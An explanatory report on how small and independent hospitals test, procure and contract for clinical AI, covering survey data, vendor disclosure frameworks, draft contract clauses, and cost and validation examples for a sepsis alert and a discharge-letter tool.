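The next table uses the 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues for hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

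| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Small hospitals test less than large ones, but whether a hospital is independent matters much more than its size. A small hospital in a large system can rely on a central team. It can also count tests on other hospitals' patients, because the survey question covered data from "your hospital or health system".

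The 2023 study suggested that hospitals skip tests because of cost, a lack of technical skill or financial reward, or a belief that nobody requires them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Some may also underestimate the harm a bad model can do. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were most likely to test models that predict inpatients' risks, and less likely to test those used for billing or outpatient follow-up.

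Small organisations also set aside a smaller share of their budgets for AI governance and safety. *AI Risk Alert* (Pennic, 2025) describes a Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders. Organisations with one or two facilities planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their combined IT and quality budget on this work, compared with 6.8% at the largest organisations. Only 15% of the small organisations were highly confident that they could give a regulator a complete explanation of their AI within 30 days, and only 34% of the largest were.

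Even a well-funded small hospital has few patients to test a model on. If it treats 100 people with sepsis in a year and the model catches 60 of them, the model's true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 50% and 70%. A hospital with 1,000 cases whose model caught 600 could narrow that range to between 57% and 63%.

All these figures are self-reported, and only about half of the invited hospitals took part. A hospital that checked a model's sensitivity once would count as having tested it, and the survey did not ask what the tests found. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, combined the answers and found that 47% of hospitals using predictive models did all three kinds of check on most or all of them, while 33% did none. Among hospitals that did all three, the number already using generative AI was the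 same as the number planning to introduce it within a year.

### What buyers now ask for

Because the federal disclosure duty is ending, hospitals have to get information from vendors when they buy a system. Two groups have written lists of what to request.

The Health AI Partnership, a collaborative run from Duke University, publishes a five-part disclosure framework that covers what the system does and for whom, how well it performs, how the vendor handles data, what integration will cost in total, and who supports and monitors the system after launch. Mark Sendak, who helped develop it, says a model card suits a clinician who needs a summary, but buyers need much more detail, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework*.

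The other list, from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), includes draft contract wording. The council is a coalition that advises the US government on threats to health services. Contributors to the guide included staff from hospitals and device makers such as Philips and Boston Scientific.

| Term | What the council suggests |
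|---|---|
| Performance by subgroup | The vendor describes its training data and the results of its bias tests, and updates both with each version |
| Updates | The vendor sends release notes 30 days ahead, and the hospital can try an update in a test system, delay it, refuse it or go back to the previous version |
| Logs | The vendor explains which activities it logs, how long it keeps the logs and whether the hospital can see them |
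| Audit | The hospital or its auditors can inspect the vendor's systems and data handling on 30 days' notice |
| Data use | The vendor trains no model on the hospital's data without written consent that names the data, the purpose and the period |
| Exit | The vendor returns the data in a usable format within 30 days, gives up to 40 hours of help with the move, and warns customers 12 to 18 months before it retires a product |

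A hospital should not copy the sample clauses unchanged, because some would hinder an auditor. One requires each side to keep the other's confidential information secret, including "performance benchmarks", for a suggested five years. Another gives the hospital ownership of the system's outputs and insights drawn from them. The hospital could argue that this covers its own test results, but the vendor could disagree, and a study like Michigan's might then stay unpublished. The contract could settle this by expressly allowing the hospital to test the product and publish the results.

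The licence clause forbids customers from reverse engineering the model or trying to extract it. An audit like Liu and Yang's, which used queries to produce a close copy of each model, might break that rule, so the contract should exempt safety testing.

The sample performance clause sets a minimum "accuracy", which a sepsis model could meet without ever raising an alert, because few patients have sepsis. The hospital should instead specify minimum sensitivity and positive predictive value at an agreed threshold. The clause also provides a refund for downtime but not for poor accuracy.

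Hospitals need to be able to stop using a product as well as inspect it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends contractual rights to pause a system, return to an earlier version and move to another service, along with access to version histories, logs and evidence on subgroups. It does not consider unrestricted access to source code necessary, and hospitals tested sepsis scores without it.

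### Which terms vendors resist

Evidence on how hospitals choose between commercial and open systems is thin and comes mostly from buyers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists one-sided contracts and vendors who refuse to sign a hospital's own business associate agreement among the main risks of buying AI, but it does not say how common they are. In one public example, MaineHealth could not reach acceptable terms with OpenEvidence.

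Some vendors try to limit their responsibility. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI scribes, Ontario tells health organisations to be cautious when a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", since health care usually is one. Saskatchewan warns them to look for clauses that let a vendor reuse patient data or pass it to third parties in breach of provincial law. Open-weight models don't solve the problem of limited vendor responsibility. Meta, for example, supplies Llama without any warranty.

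Vendors also withhold documentation. In the Black Book survey, 41% of hospital leaders said they could not get enough of it, including model cards and drift reports, and Pennic calls this the top barrier to an audit. But 71% of the hospitals had not yet fully implemented their own AI policies, so vendors are only part of the problem.

The right to refuse an update is probably the hardest right to negotiate with a vendor that runs one version for all its customers. As a reasonable compromise, the vendor could keep the old version available for a fixed period while the hospital tests the new one.

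Liability for harm to patients is also unsettled. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association argued in a brief that doctors, developers and health care organisations should each be responsible for their own part. The council's sample clause caps the vendor's liability, with exceptions such as privacy violations and gross negligence. The exceptions do not include ordinary errors that injure a patient, although the council's own advice warns against capping damages inappropriately in such cases.

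### Help from outside the hospital

Independent hospitals have no central team, so they have the most to gain from shared testing. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* reports on focus groups that Ulizio, Dua and colleagues held at the Texas Medical Center in Houston in 2025. Participants worried that validation happens mostly in well-resourced places like their own.

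The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and vendors, has a public registry of model cards. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* includes a completed example for Aidoc's software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Unlike ONC's disclosure rule, the registry lets a small hospital compare products before contacting a vendor, but each card is the vendor's description of its own product.

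An assurance laboratory would go further by independently testing a product on patients from several hospitals. CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* presents model cards as one of many resources for independent quality assurance, but most of that support is still to come.

Free software, such as Epic's open-source package Seismometer, can already help hospitals evaluate models on their own data. These tools calculate and plot the measures, but staff still have to decide which patients had the condition and match them to the model's scores, work that took the Michigan researchers so much care.

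Public health systems have tried buying AI tools jointly. In England, regional imaging networks jointly chose tools for reading chest scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* explains that the networks had no authority to sign contracts for their member hospital trusts, so some let one trust lead and others had every trust sign its own contract. These arrangements delayed preparations by several weeks. Rejected suppliers also disputed the decisions, sometimes with legal challenges.

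Canada Health Infoway, a national body, has published a list of nine approved AI scribe vendors. Such a list saves each clinic from repeating the same paperwork. But Ontario's approved scribes made mistakes in every simulated test, so clinics still have to check the notes.

Pooling test results would help small hospitals more than joint purchasing. If five hospitals with 100 sepsis cases each combined their test results, they could estimate sensitivity to within about four percentage points instead of ten, provided that the model performed similarly at all five.

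### A sepsis alert and a letter-drafting tool

Suppose an independent American hospital uses Epic's record software and admits 12,000 patients a year, 600 of whom have sepsis. It has two data analysts and no machine learning engineers. It wants a sepsis alert and a tool that drafts discharge letters.

The council's guide sorts AI into four levels of impact. A tool that supports a clinician who makes the final decision counts as medium impact, while a triage system or a model that influences treatment planning counts as high. A sepsis alert could fit either description, but the hospital should treat it as high impact because doctors review only the patients it flags.

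To build its own alert, the hospital would need engineers, a live feed of patient data and someone to fix faults at night, and it would have only a few hundred cases a year to train the model on. Epic's second version can train on the hospital's own patients and is ready to connect, so it is the sensible choice if the hospital tests it first. If the hospital ran the model for six months without showing staff the alerts, analysts would collect about 300 sepsis cases, enough to estimate sensitivity to within six percentage points. If the model caught 60% of cases with a PPV in the range Wong and colleagues found, staff would assess four to eight flagged patients a day. The hospital should not switch the alert on if most of the warnings come after doctors have ordered antibiotics.

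Discharge letters are easier to check. A doctor reads every draft, though a tired doctor may approve a wrong dose. The patient's record also remains available, so a reviewer can compare a letter with its source months later, which is impossible for a scribe's note once the recording is gone. The hospital can test several models on 300 past admissions within weeks, without waiting for outcomes, and repeat the test whenever a vendor changes its model. This makes switching suppliers much easier than it is with the sepsis alert.

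If the model reads 10,000 tokens of the record and writes 700 for each letter, 24,000 letters over two years would cost about $655, or three cents each, at the prices OpenAI charged Weng and colleagues. Packaged products cost more, but a hosted commercial model would still be the cheaper option. A business associate agreement with a ban on training would cover the patient data.

A local server would cost far more per letter. If the hospital spent $50,000 on hardware to run a smaller open-weight model and $100,000 on a half-time engineer over the two years, each letter would cost about $6. That is hard to justify for this hospital. But a French or German hospital might have a policy against sending records to a company under American control, and $6 is less than five minutes of a doctor's time at $100 an hour. That hospital could reasonably choose the local model, or rent an open-weight one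 from a European host, if the drafts passed the same test.

A policy like that would be less likely to change the choice of sepsis alert, because the record software already holds the data that the score uses. It could still matter if the vendor sends the data to another company's cloud to calculate the score, so the hospital should ask before the silent run begins where the calculation takes place.
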